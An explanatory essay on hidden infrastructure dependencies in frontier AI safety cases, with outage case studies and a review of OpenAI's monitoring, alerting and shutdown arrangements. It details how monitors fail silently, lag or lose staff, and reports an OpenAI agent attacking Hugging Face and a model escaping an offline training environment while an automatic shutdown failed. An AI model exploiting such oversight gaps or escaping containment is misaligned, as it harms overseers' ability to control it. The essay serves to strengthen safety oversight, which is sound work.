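# Hidden infrastructure assumptions in AI safety cases and risk frameworks

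## Safety cases, risk frameworks and the services they depend on

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft have written them for decades, and developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have recently adopted the idea. Many arguments about AI safety rely on safeguards, such as a second program that monitors the AI, a person who reviews suspicious cases, or a command that shuts the system down. Each of these needs electricity, a network, computers, available staff and usually several outside companies. An argument that relies on these being available makes an infrastructure assumption. If the written safety case omits that assumption, an outage can make its conclusion false without anything in the document indicating the problem.

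### What goes into a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough". In the paper's sample case, the yearly chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The arguments are a hierarchy of claims which, if true, together imply that the system meets the objectives. The evidence comes from test results and expert reports. The scope describes the system and its setting and lists the assumptions on which the rest of the case depends. The system counts as unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Normally the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator decides whether to go ahead.

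Authors often draw a safety case's argument as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the most common style, a top goal branches into smaller goals and ends in "solutions", which are pointers to data or results. An oval marked with an A holds an assumption, but the notation doesn't require one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points to a frontier AI example in which evidence sits directly under a claim, with no argument connecting them. Infrastructure assumptions tend to go unstated in this gap. For example, a test score shows that a monitor recognises harmful actions, but the safety case also needs an argument that the monitor will be running.

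Safety cases began in the UK nuclear industry in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). The regulator set a goal and the operator argued how its plant met it, because fixed rules tend to lag behind the technology. Offshore oil and gas adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

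The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006 showed how a safety case can become mere paperwork. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopted safety cases because the method looked sensible, without firm evidence that it works.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues were among the first to propose safety cases for advanced AI, in *Safety Cases* (2024). By September 2026, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The company calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

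A risk framework, which many developers call a safety framework, is a company-wide policy that sets out how the developer assesses severe risks from its models, which capabilities count as dangerous, and which safeguards a model needs once it has them. OpenAI (2026), for instance, has a Preparedness Framework for the most serious risks and in May added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. A safety case covers one system, and Buhl and colleagues stress that it must explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable, not just show that the developer follows it. If a developer promises in its framework to monitor AI agents, the safety case has to show that the monitoring works for the particular agent, servers and staff rota involved, because citing the promise alone would carry its omissions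 into the case.

### A five-line argument and what must be running

Here is an invented case for an AI agent that changes settings on a company's computers:

1. Claim: the agent will not complete a seriously harmful change.
2. Argument: a monitor checks every action and catches the harmful ones in time for staff to stop them.
3. Evidence: in trials the monitor flagged 99 of the 100 harmful actions that testers planted.
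4. Context: the agent works only on the company's internal systems.
5. Assumption: harmful actions in real use will resemble the planted ones.

The argument depends mostly on line 2, especially the words "every" and "in time". The evidence in line 3 comes from days when everything was switched on. Line 2 can hold on other days only if many services are running.

| Service | What line 2 needs from it | A failure that breaks line 2 |
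|---|---|---|
| Power | Live servers for the monitor and live screens for the staff | The office goes dark; the data centre has generators and the agent works on |
| Network | A path from the agent to the monitor and back | The link to the monitor drops; the link to the company's systems stays up |
| Computing | Enough capacity to check actions as fast as the agent takes them | Another job takes the monitor's processors |
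| Identity service, which verifies who is logging in | Access for the reviewer and for the stop command | The reviewer cannot sign in; the agent keeps a session it opened earlier |
| Logging | A complete record for the monitor to read | The log stops filling, and the monitor finds nothing wrong in an empty file |
| Staff on duty | Someone awake, trained and free to act | A gap in the night rota, or a hundred alerts at once |
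| Vendors | A working cloud host, model provider and paging company | The paging company has an outage and alerts reach nobody |

*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) defines infrastructure as the hardware, networking, storage, cybersecurity and other systems that support an AI system, and distinguishes the organisations that use it, host it, set it up and develop its parts. This division helps in drawing up a list like the one above. A company that keeps an AI machine on its own premises is both user and host, but it still depends on several developers for the chips, the operating system and other parts. The definition does not cover staff, so anyone writing a safety argument has to add them.

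The rows are also not independent. If the monitor, the log and the paging service all run on one cloud provider, a single fault can disable all three, which engineers call a common-cause failure. *SoK* (2026), a survey of frontier AI in critical infrastructure, warns of such shared cloud dependencies and recommends that operators inventory what their AI systems depend on.

### Stated, unstated and unthought-of

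The sentence "a trained reviewer answers every alert within 30 minutes, day and night" states an assumption, so a reader can ask for the rota and the response times, and ask what happens when the rota has a gap. An unstated assumption is one the author relies on and would agree to at once if asked, but has not written down, for example, that the monitor needs the network.

Asking the author won't reveal an assumption that nobody has thought of. For example, the monitor and the shutdown command may both rely on the same login service, and the two teams that built them may never have compared designs. To find this shared dependency, someone has to trace the commands and feedback through the whole system, as in the hazard analysis method STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), or switch off the login service and see what stops working.

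The sample case by Buhl and colleagues shows how easily an assumption can go unstated. The system it describes includes an AI assistant that watches user activity and flags suspected violations to a member of staff. The sample's stated assumptions are about capability, and allow for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt and equip the model, and for some further training. None of them covers whether the assistant is running or the member of staff is at work. The sample is only an illustration, and its central argument is that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, so losing the assistant would not by itself overturn the conclusion. But Buhl and colleagues expect developers of more dangerous models to base their arguments on safeguards, and the same omission would be serious in those cases.

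A published safety case has gaps of this kind too. Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers do not want). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praised the case as unusually explicit about its structure, but found it unclear whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails. It also found it unclear which teams would use the model and what oversight applied. Without knowing which safeguards are in place, nobody can list the services they depend on. The review also asked for a justified period of validity.

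*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades frameworks partly on whether they state the assumptions behind their assurance. One framework scored 50% on that criterion because it acknowledged that safety cases need many assumptions but did not specify them. For automated monitoring, the evaluation suggests assumptions a developer might add: that the model's written reasoning is faithful, that the testers are expert, and that the monitor and model do not collude. These are good suggestions, but they all concern the behaviour of models and testers, and they leave out the assumption that the monitor is running. A short list of examples proves little, but it suggests that people looking for missing assumptions can overlook those about infrastructure.

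### Why the AI does not simply stop as well

An outage is dangerous when the AI, or something it started, keeps acting after its safeguard has stopped. A power cut ends the harmful actions along with the monitoring if the AI, its safeguards and everything it controls share one supply and go down together. Many deployments are not built that way. The model may run in a data centre with its own generators, while the monitor runs in another region and the reviewer uses a laptop at home. Most of the failures in the table remove one service and leave the others up. Even after a model stops, a job it scheduled for midnight will still run and delete the files. A blackout can also turn off a city's traffic lights while driverless cars keep running on battery power, as happened to Waymo in San Francisco in December 2025.

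A lost service can undermine a safety claim in four ways. The simplest is that the safeguard stops working while the AI keeps running. If the monitor's server crashes and the agent doesn't need the monitor's permission to act, the claim that "a monitor checks every action" becomes false. People may not notice, because a crashed monitor produces no alerts, and neither does a working monitor when nothing is wrong.

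A safeguard can also keep working but run too slowly. If an agent takes ten actions a minute and a fault cuts its monitor's capacity from twelve checks a minute to eight, unchecked actions pile up at two a minute. After an hour, 120 are waiting and the newest will wait 15 minutes for its check. Every action is still checked eventually, so a dashboard that counts checks per action won't reveal the delay. If the agent must wait for each verdict, the slowdown only delays the agent, unless someone has set a timeout that lets an action through unchecked after thirty seconds. Human review adds further delay. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), but that is a long time for an agent that acts every few seconds.

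Stopping the AI can itself do harm. An agent stopped halfway through moving a database may leave it split between two machines, with neither copy usable. If people rely on the AI for something urgent, a halt that looks safe takes away its help when other services are also failing.

Problems can also arise when the service returns. In the example above, the repaired monitor checks twelve actions a minute while ten new ones arrive, so it needs another hour to clear the backlog of 120. During that hour, staff receive alerts about changes that have already taken effect and that the agent has since built on. The monitor may also restart with a list of permissions from before the outage, in which case an account that staff closed in the meantime will still look valid.

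### Failing open and failing closed

A system fails open if the AI carries on after losing a safeguard, and fails closed if the AI stops or something blocks it. Failing closed avoids running the AI without the safeguard, but stopping can also do harm, so neither is the safe choice in general. A designer may want to choose differently for different actions. For example, the AI can perhaps keep reading files unmonitored for ten minutes, but should probably wait for monitoring to return before deleting one. If nobody chooses, the software's default settings determine what happens.

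OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 contain a fail-closed rule. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. The rule covers absent staff, but on its own it does not cover a failed monitor, which raises no alert. To cover that failure, the monitor would have to send a regular "still running" signal, and the run would have to pause whenever the signal failed to arrive. The pause command would also need a working connection to the training machines. "Fail-closed" therefore describes how a system responds to the loss of a particular service, and a safety case that uses the term should name that service.

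A middle course is a degraded mode, a defined way of running with some services slow, partial or missing. Habli and colleagues describe a pattern from aviation in which a monitor watches an AI component in flight and switches to a simpler conventional function if performance drops below a threshold. For high-risk or irreversible actions in critical infrastructure, *SoK* recommends AI authority that is limited, observable and reversible, with a human fallback, and it calls for exercises in degraded mode. The fallback has its own assumptions, such as that people can still do the job by hand, but those who have not done so for two years may not be able to take it back at short notice.

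### Keeping the argument true after deployment

Feakins and colleagues argue more broadly that frontier AI safety cases adopt the name and rationale of older safety cases but are not maintained throughout a system's life. In nuclear power or defence, the case starts with the design and lasts until decommissioning. The AI versions mostly justify deploying a finished model on the ground that tests found nothing bad enough to prevent it. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the argument. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that merely confirms a decision already taken.

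The complaint fairly describes most of the 2024 literature, though Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some of it touches on later monitoring and earlier design. OpenAI's guidelines also partly address the complaint. According to 卜, they apply before a training run starts or continues, require a member of another team to write a dissenting report, and require an immediate plan to pause the affected runs if a new problem might invalidate the case. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice that September.

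The BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded) offers a fuller alternative, though Ibrahim Habli is an author of both papers, so it is not an independent second opinion. It places the argument about the model inside a larger one about the whole system, including redundancy, monitoring, human oversight and staffing levels. The top claim is that the system stays sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, and it splits into safety within the defined operating context and safety outside it. The loss of a service belongs in the second part, because a system whose defined context includes a network is outside that context when the network fails. Habli and colleagues observe that work on frontier AI safety cases has mostly examined a model's capabilities apart from any particular deployment. An argument built that way has no obvious place to address the loss of a service.

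Infrastructure is another reason to keep a safety case up to date, because it can change while the model stays the same. For example, the cloud host could move the monitor to another region, or the company could drop the night shift to save money. Either change could make line 2 of the five-line argument false. The sample case by Buhl and colleagues has an expiry condition that requires a new safety case once the model's capabilities outgrow the margin allowed for them, but dropping the night shift would not trigger it.

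## Cases in which lost services defeated a safety measure

Outages have already made claims like line 2 of that five-line argument false. In two of the incidents below, both involving driverless cars in San Francisco, a failure removed a safeguard on an AI system. The overlapping outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in September 2026 affected services that a company might use as safeguards, but news reports don't mention any safeguard failing. The other cases (Facebook, Cloudflare, the Gulf data centres, Microsoft and US air traffic control) are analogies, because nobody was relying on those systems to oversee an AI. But an AI safeguard could easily depend on the same kind of network, login page or backup site.

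### Waymo's remote staff, December 2025

When one of Waymo's driverless cars is unsure what to do, it can send a question to a remote human agent, who gives advice but does not steer. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car will sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it can go. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) explained that a car that asks waits for the answer, and that this "usually happens promptly". The safeguard depends on a mobile connection and, less obviously, on agents being free to answer.

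On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, as Fortune reported. Traffic signals went dark from about noon, and for five hours Waymo's cars had little trouble with them. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. At about 5 pm, however, they began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual. The agents handling them fell behind, and some cars were left waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. It had already begun calling cars back at about 3 pm because some of its own facilities had lost power, according to a footnote in the filing.

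Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage, meaning two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Many cars must have stopped more than once, although the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, later described the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo points out that some stops had ordinary causes such as congestion. Over 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA counted at least 63 instances in which someone had to go and move the car.

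*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects on emergency services. A disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance on its way to a call and delayed it by 40 minutes. Firefighters at the burning substation had to move a car to let other units in. Another car blocked a unit heading for a second fire, and a dispatcher who called Waymo about it was still on hold ten minutes later. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold.

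The hotline was the backup for cars that the remote agents had failed to get moving, but Waymo told a city hearing in March that the same surge had slowed both the agents and the hotline. There had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during an emergency without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after a text message from the mayor.

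Suspending the service did not clear the streets either. The city received the largest share of the reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. SFMTA is careful about how much to blame on the cars, because city staff don't keep their records to measure robotaxis and the blackout itself pushed emergency calls about 40% above the daily average, most of them unrelated to Waymo.

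Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that several experts at first suspected the blackout had knocked out mobile service and cut the cars off from their remote staff. But Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, told Fortune that he saw an "operational management failure" and no sign of faulty software in the cars. He said Waymo could not cope with so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble started.

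Waymo's later account fits Koopman's diagnosis better. If the cars had lost their connection, people would probably have had to fetch many more of them, but nearly all eventually drove on. The legal scholar Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that, because some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, agents who took requests in the wrong order could have made the delays much longer than a staff shortage alone would have.

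A month before the blackout, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance. The auditors reviewed training and working practices, watched operations for several days, and confirmed that Waymo followed an industry guide to the uses of remote assistance. A companion audit found that Waymo's process for managing its safety case met an international standard. The announcement does not include the number of requests the staff could answer at once, or any test of a surge. Both audits could be accurate even if the safety case assumed that a remote agent promptly answers every request, an assumption that held on most days, presumably including those of the site visit.

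Outsiders still can't check whether it is true now. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, roughly one for every 43, but that figure is from February 2026, two months after the blackout. At the hearing in March, the company's representatives declined to give a ratio. Outsiders would also need to know how often cars request help, but the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven driverless-car companies it questioned refused to disclose this. Half of Waymo's agents work overseas, which gives some protection against a power cut at one office but does little to help with a surge in requests.

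By the end of January, Waymo had added an internal alert for sudden rises in cars' questions about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there would ask less often. Reducing the number of questions is probably better than hiring enough staff for the worst night of the year, but it also relies on assumptions. Somebody or something has to recognise the blackout and mark the right area, and the message has to reach the cars. An earthquake that also took down mobile masts could block the message. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

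In August 2023, around ten cars belonging to Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in the city, stopped in the North Beach district and blocked traffic. Cruise blamed a music festival several miles away, where the crowd's phones had congested the mobile network and delayed its connection to the cars. The assumption that a car can reach a remote agent whenever it needs one failed because of heavy phone use, even though no equipment had broken and no power had failed.

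The Waymo and Cruise cars both failed closed, staying where they were when they got no answer. A stationary car is unlikely to hit anybody, but in a traffic lane it can still block an ambulance. Smith had argued for years that the industry's definition of a safe stopped state should exclude that kind of stop. A safety case with the claim "on loss of remote assistance the vehicle stops" also needs to specify where it stops and how long it may have to stay there.

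### Three AI services at once, September 2026

A company that uses one AI model to monitor another may name a second provider as a fallback in case the first goes down. The fallback works only if the two providers fail at different times. On 3 September 2026, three of the largest providers had overlapping outages. The times below, in UTC, come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

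| Service | Errors began | Errors ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | About 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 13:30 | About three and a half hours later for some services | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 14:43 | 15:17, with a second episode later | A routing error |

All three were therefore disrupted for at least 34 minutes. The failures were partial, so some requests will have got through. The disruption also affected the Claude and Grok APIs, which other companies' software, including any monitor built on those models, would use to send requests. Outages at a single provider are common, but Walker (2026) noted that day in *Widespread AI outage underway* that it was unusual for all three to be down together.

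Nobody has confirmed a common cause, and the overlap may have been a coincidence. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so other organisations were evidently using the Memphis centre, but no public information connects that failure to Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare, whose services many websites use, had reported no major incidents at the time.

If a company's monitor and fallback were both returning errors that morning, the assumption "if the first provider fails, the second will be available" was false whatever the reason. The reason does affect how much to trust the fallback afterwards. Coincidences of this size should be rare, whereas two providers that rent machines in the same building will keep failing together. A customer can't find out from a status page whether providers share a building and would have to ask them, preferably before signing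 a contract.

### Facebook and Cloudflare lose their repair tools

Repair tools and shutdown commands both work only if a person can reach the machine. Facebook lost that access for about six hours on 4 October 2021. According to a post the next day by Santosh Janardhan, the company's head of infrastructure, staff doing routine maintenance ran a command to check the capacity of the private network that joins Facebook's data centres. The command disconnected all of them. Facebook had a program for catching dangerous commands, but a bug in it let this one through.

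Facebook's name servers, which tell other computers where to find its sites, were set to withdraw from the internet automatically if they could not reach a data centre. That rule makes sense when one location has a bad connection, because traffic goes to the healthy ones. This time every location had a bad connection, so all the name servers withdrew and other computers could no longer find Facebook's sites.

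Engineers then found that many of their diagnostic tools relied on the same name servers. Their separate emergency network was also down. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where protections against intruders slowed their access to the buildings and then to the routers. If Facebook's safety case had included the claim that engineers could reach the equipment over an independent network, that claim would have been false. Facebook regularly rehearsed the loss of a whole data centre or region, and Janardhan credited that practice with a smooth recovery, but the company had never rehearsed the loss of the network connecting its data centres.

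Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had a similar problem on 18 November 2025. According to an account its chief executive, Matthew Prince, published that day, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used by a machine-learning model that detects bots. Cloudflare sends this file to its machines every few minutes. The larger file exceeded the software's size limit, and the software crashed. Visitors to many sites, including ChatGPT, got error pages. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

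Customers who wanted to change their settings or route traffic around Cloudflare needed its dashboard. The dashboard was mostly working, but its login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which was down. Customers who were already logged in could still use the dashboard, but most others were locked out. After engineers replaced the bad file, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard and disrupted access again. If one of the locked-out customers had been relying on the dashboard to cut off an AI agent, the claim "staff can block the agent's traffic from the control panel at any time" would have been false for hours.

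The bot detector also failed in two ways, depending on which version of Cloudflare's software a customer used. The newer version returned errors, which people notice. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so customers with rules against bots could have turned away real people. An AI monitor could fail like the older version, by continuing to run while issuing meaningless scores.

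Less than three weeks later, on 5 December, Cloudflare had another outage. A kill switch triggered this one, which lasted about 25 minutes. Engineers used the company's standard procedure to switch off a filtering rule, but they had never applied it to a rule of that type, and it exposed an old bug that crashed part of the network.

### Strikes on Gulf data centres, March 2026

Cloud companies let customers spread a system over several "availability zones", groups of data centres in one region with separate power and some distance between them. A fire or a failed transformer should affect only one zone. Someone who runs copies of a monitor in two zones can argue that it will survive the loss of either, but the argument holds only if no single failure can disable both.

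In the first days of the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Amazon Web Services reported that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and firefighting caused water damage. Two of the three zones in the company's Emirates region were badly impaired. Amazon's storage service there could tolerate the loss of one zone, but failed substantially only after a second was lost. The company advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world.

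The distance between zones protects against accidents, but an attacker may choose sites precisely because they belong to the same company or serve the same customers. Bahrain is a separate Amazon region in a different country, but a customer who had planned to fall back on it as the nearest other region could have lost it as well. Some customers may also have faced legal limits on moving their data abroad. The claim "The monitor runs at two independent sites" might have been fair in February but was false by the first week of March, although nobody had changed the monitor or moved a server.

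A safety case can reasonably leave war out of its scope, but it should say so, because a reader who sees "two independent sites" will not guess that the sites are independent only in peacetime.

### Microsoft and US air traffic control, November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed for nearly 24 hours, and the next day the US Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide. Roda's *When nobody checks the work* points out that both incidents followed routine changes and that neither has been linked to AI.

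Microsoft's safeguard was automatic failover, which moves users from failing servers to healthy ones and needs spare capacity on the healthy ones. Microsoft (2026) describes a hidden Windows defect, present only in the configuration that Exchange Online used, that made servers stop responding under heavy load. North American traffic then reached its daily peak while some servers were out for planned maintenance and the email gateways were carrying traffic that Microsoft had shifted from its Teams chat service. According to Microsoft, the system would normally have coped with all three at once.

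As servers dropped out during Microsoft's Exchange outage, failover passed their load to the others and overloaded those too. CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe* traces this effect in network traffic data. Users' devices kept trying to reconnect, which made recovery harder. The assumption that other servers can take over a failed server's work holds only up to some number of failures, and Microsoft evidently didn't know that number.

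EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026) reports that an earlier review by Microsoft blamed a software fix that had been rolling out for more than three months without visible harm. This matters for AI safety cases because people cite that kind of record to show that a change is safe. The range of affected services matters too. It included email, Teams, Microsoft Defender, which watches for security threats, and Intune, which manages a company's devices. A company could have lost some of its monitoring, its usual way of alerting staff and one of its means of locking a machine on the same day.

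The FAA's controllers depend on a telecommunications network run by a contractor, L3Harris. At about 3:30 pm on 13 November, instability spread across 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports. According to the FAA's account in Hanson (2026), *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds overwhelmed ageing equipment. The attempts came from two sites, in Texas and Arkansas, and L3Harris had been installing a new router at the Arkansas site. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites, and departures resumed at 8:15 pm.

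The parties still disagree about the cause. L3Harris (2026) blames two incompatible types of router, says a recent switch from copper to fibre made the problem worse, and stresses that years of testing had not revealed it. The router's manufacturer had said earlier in November that its device worked as the installer had configured it. The head of the FAA sided with the manufacturer in testimony covered by ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). On any of these accounts, a change at a remote site disrupted most of the country's control centres.

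Roda notes that the FAA's backup communications run on the same network as the main ones, so the assumption that controllers could switch to the backup if the main link failed was false for any fault in the network itself. The transportation secretary faulted L3Harris for taking too long to find and contain the problem, and told Congress that his department must watch its contractors more closely, according to Scripps News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026).

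The ground stop was a fail-closed response, and it worked. An aircraft still on the ground can wait much more safely than a robotaxi at a junction. But the FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights, though it cautioned that the stop did not directly cause all of them.

### What the cases share

In most of these cases, the event that weakened the safeguard also increased the demand on it. The blackout that cut power to Waymo's buildings also caused the requests that overwhelmed its agents, and the load on Microsoft's working servers rose as other servers failed. Testing either system under normal conditions and load would not have revealed the problem. Waymo has not published how many requests it received or how many its agents could handle, so outsiders can't calculate how fast the backlog grew.

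The backups also tended to share something with the systems they backed up. For the FAA and Facebook it was a network, and for Cloudflare it was a login test. At Waymo, the same surge of work slowed both the agents and the hotline. The Gulf sites faced the same adversary, a link that would not appear on a wiring diagram. This is an old problem in nuclear safety, where the standard example is Fukushima in 2011, when one tsunami disabled nearly all of the plant's backup generators. The September AI outages are the exception, since nobody has shown that the three providers had anything in common except that they failed on the same morning.

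People were often slow to understand what had gone wrong. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, coincidentally went down at the same time. San Francisco's mayor had to phone Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to be taken off the road. A safety case that allows staff 30 minutes to respond to a failure should count from when the failure starts, because these organisations spent much of that time working out what had failed.

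These cases were selected because something failed, so they can't show how often such failures happen. Operators have little reason to publish a report when a backup site takes over as planned. The cases can still help readers of a safety case identify plausible claims to be suspicious of. "Independent network", "answers promptly" and "another server takes over" had all been true for months or years, and in each case the people relying on the claim learned during the emergency that it was no longer true.

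## Reading developers' safety documents for what they leave unsaid

Outsiders usually have to judge a developer's safeguards from the documents it chooses to publish, and few of these deal directly with outages. A reader can still learn a lot by asking four questions about each safeguard:

1. What does it need in order to work?
2. Who staffs it, and at what hours?
3. What happens to the AI system when the safeguard is down?
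4. Has anyone tested that by switching the safeguard off?

A document's answer to each question is stated, partly stated or missing. An answer is partly stated if it helps but doesn't fully answer the question. For example, a promise to page the on-call team shows that the safeguard needs people and a paging service, but not whether anyone is on call on a Sunday night. A missing answer doesn't prove that the design is bad, but the reader can ask about it next.

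The verbs matter too. A developer that "requires" monitoring has promised more than one that "aims" to issue alerts quickly, and a system described as "built to" survive a failure may never have faced one.

### OpenAI's two half-hours

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In response, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and set up a broader monitoring system. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes both measures. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word fragment) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

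OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

That rule rightly requires staff who are unsure to stop the run. But the first half-hour starts only when the monitor detects something, so it never starts if the monitor is down. The second depends on a page reaching someone. Even if everything works, the two periods add up to an hour, in which an agent taking ten actions a minute would take 600. OpenAI names the teams but doesn't give their staffing levels or hours, or explain what happens if nobody answers.

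The document is more informative about computing. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the model being monitored, though the share varies a lot between jobs. A job that runs the model on 1,000 processors would therefore need about 200 more for monitoring. If 100 of those fail, either the job slows down or some of its activity goes unchecked, at least for a while. OpenAI doesn't explain which, or whether it reserves processors for monitoring or shares them with other research. If they are shared, researchers would be tempted to borrow them before a deadline.

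OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) lists four layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. The probes read the model's internal activity, so they probably run alongside the model and would fail when it does. The larger investigators could run elsewhere and fail while the model kept running. If each layer passes cases to the next, as the August stages do, the later layers are not backups, and losing the reviewer could keep cases from reaching them.

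Much of OpenAI's August announcement is about attackers. OpenAI designed its network controls so that a single compromised job or supporting service can't by itself open a path to the internet. The document contains no similar promise about a service that merely breaks. Some of the security work probably also helps with outages. For instance, OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services, and having fewer shared services leaves fewer ways for a common-cause failure to occur. But the company expects AI models to do most security work soon, so an outage of those models could weaken several safeguards at once.

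OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. On a charitable reading, monitoring must be active at every moment, so a run must stop when its monitor stops, and the system fails closed. But the requirement could also mean only that a team must set up monitoring before starting a run, which may then continue if the monitor stops. Anyone judging a safety case built on this requirement should ask which OpenAI means.

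### An alert that worked and a shutdown that did not

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model contacted an outside chatbot from a training environment that was supposed to be offline. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until staff stopped it.

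The alert came in half OpenAI's target time, but an automatic shutdown failed. The August announcement had not mentioned this shutdown. If the August rule on critical alerts applied, staff should also have paused the run themselves within half an hour, so it went on for about two hours too long. TechSpot gives no reason for the delay, but staff may have believed that the automatic shutdown had worked. A safety case that relies on an automatic stop needs a way for staff to confirm that the AI has stopped.

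OpenAI published its guidelines for training safety cases eight days later. As 卜 reported them, the guidelines require a run to pause if no one acknowledges an alert in time. This rule also protects against a paging failure, because no one can acknowledge a page that never arrives. The protection works only if the timer that triggers the pause runs separately from the paging service.

But the rule alone would not have stopped the September run, because someone acknowledged that alert within minutes. Acknowledging an alert may only mean pressing a button, so OpenAI would need a second timer that starts at the acknowledgment and pauses the run unless someone records a decision to let it continue.

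The guidelines also partly answer the questions about needs and staffing. 卜 reports that OpenAI wants tamper-proof records of all agent interactions in reinforcement learning, evaluations and internal deployment, so investigators can trace what happened. A reader should ask whether a run stops if the recording fails. The senior leader in charge of a run is directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews. This makes someone responsible for the assumptions, though that leader probably wouldn't notice if a monitor stopped overnight.

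The plan to pause runs when a new problem undermines the safety case could also cover the loss of a monitor. But its example is a newly found security vulnerability, and a team might treat a failed monitor as a routine fault and wait for the repair rather than pause.

### A halt system that stops the models if it fails

In November OpenAI described Control Room, a service for tracking and stopping all the model workloads on its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the service halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. OpenAI designed the service to keep running when other systems fail, and to cut off the models' output if the service itself fails.

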